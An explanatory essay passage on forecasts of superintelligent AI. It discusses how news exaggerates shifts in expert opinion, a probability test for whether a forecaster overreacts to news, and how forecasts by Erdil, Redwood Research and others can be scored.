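News reports can make such shifts look larger and more uniform than they are. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in Defense One, a defence news site, that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Experts could agree with that statement whether they put the chance at 10 percent or 90 percent. People who change their minds are also more newsworthy than people who don't, so a month of headlines about them doesn't show how many researchers changed their minds. Those who do don't always reach their conclusions independently. Mother Jones describes the group that fears AI catastrophe as a small world, in which Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who also gave an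 alarming forecast that month.

Some believers thought others were going too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also complains that they should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast they were moving.

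Probability theory supports that complaint. A forecaster who can tell that next month's news will probably raise an estimate, on average, should raise it now. For someone who uses evidence well, the expected change is therefore always zero. It follows that if the initial probability of an event is p, the squares of all the changes up to the day when the answer is known should add up, on average, to

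p(1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster first gave an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 a 40 percent chance, then 15, then 35, then 60. The squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average. They already total about 0.17, and the last step, to 0 or 100 percent, will add at least 0.16, so the total will exceed 0.24 whether or not the explosion happens. One case could be bad luck, but the same result across many forecasts would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. The AI Futures Project could make this test possible by publishing the probability of the same event by the same date in every update.

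Doubters can also make forecasts precise enough to score. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, and his view was far more cautious than Patel's. Suppose an observer equally trusts Erdil and a believer who gives the explosion an 80 percent chance. When 2029 begins, the observer should trust whichever was right four times as much as the other (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4).

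Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has tried to make believers' forecasts equally easy to score. In its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster who had thought unusually fast progress plausible for 2025 lowered the odds of full research automation before 2028 after that progress did not occur. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be proved true or false, and argues that it probably won't come true by the deadline, which is now only months away.
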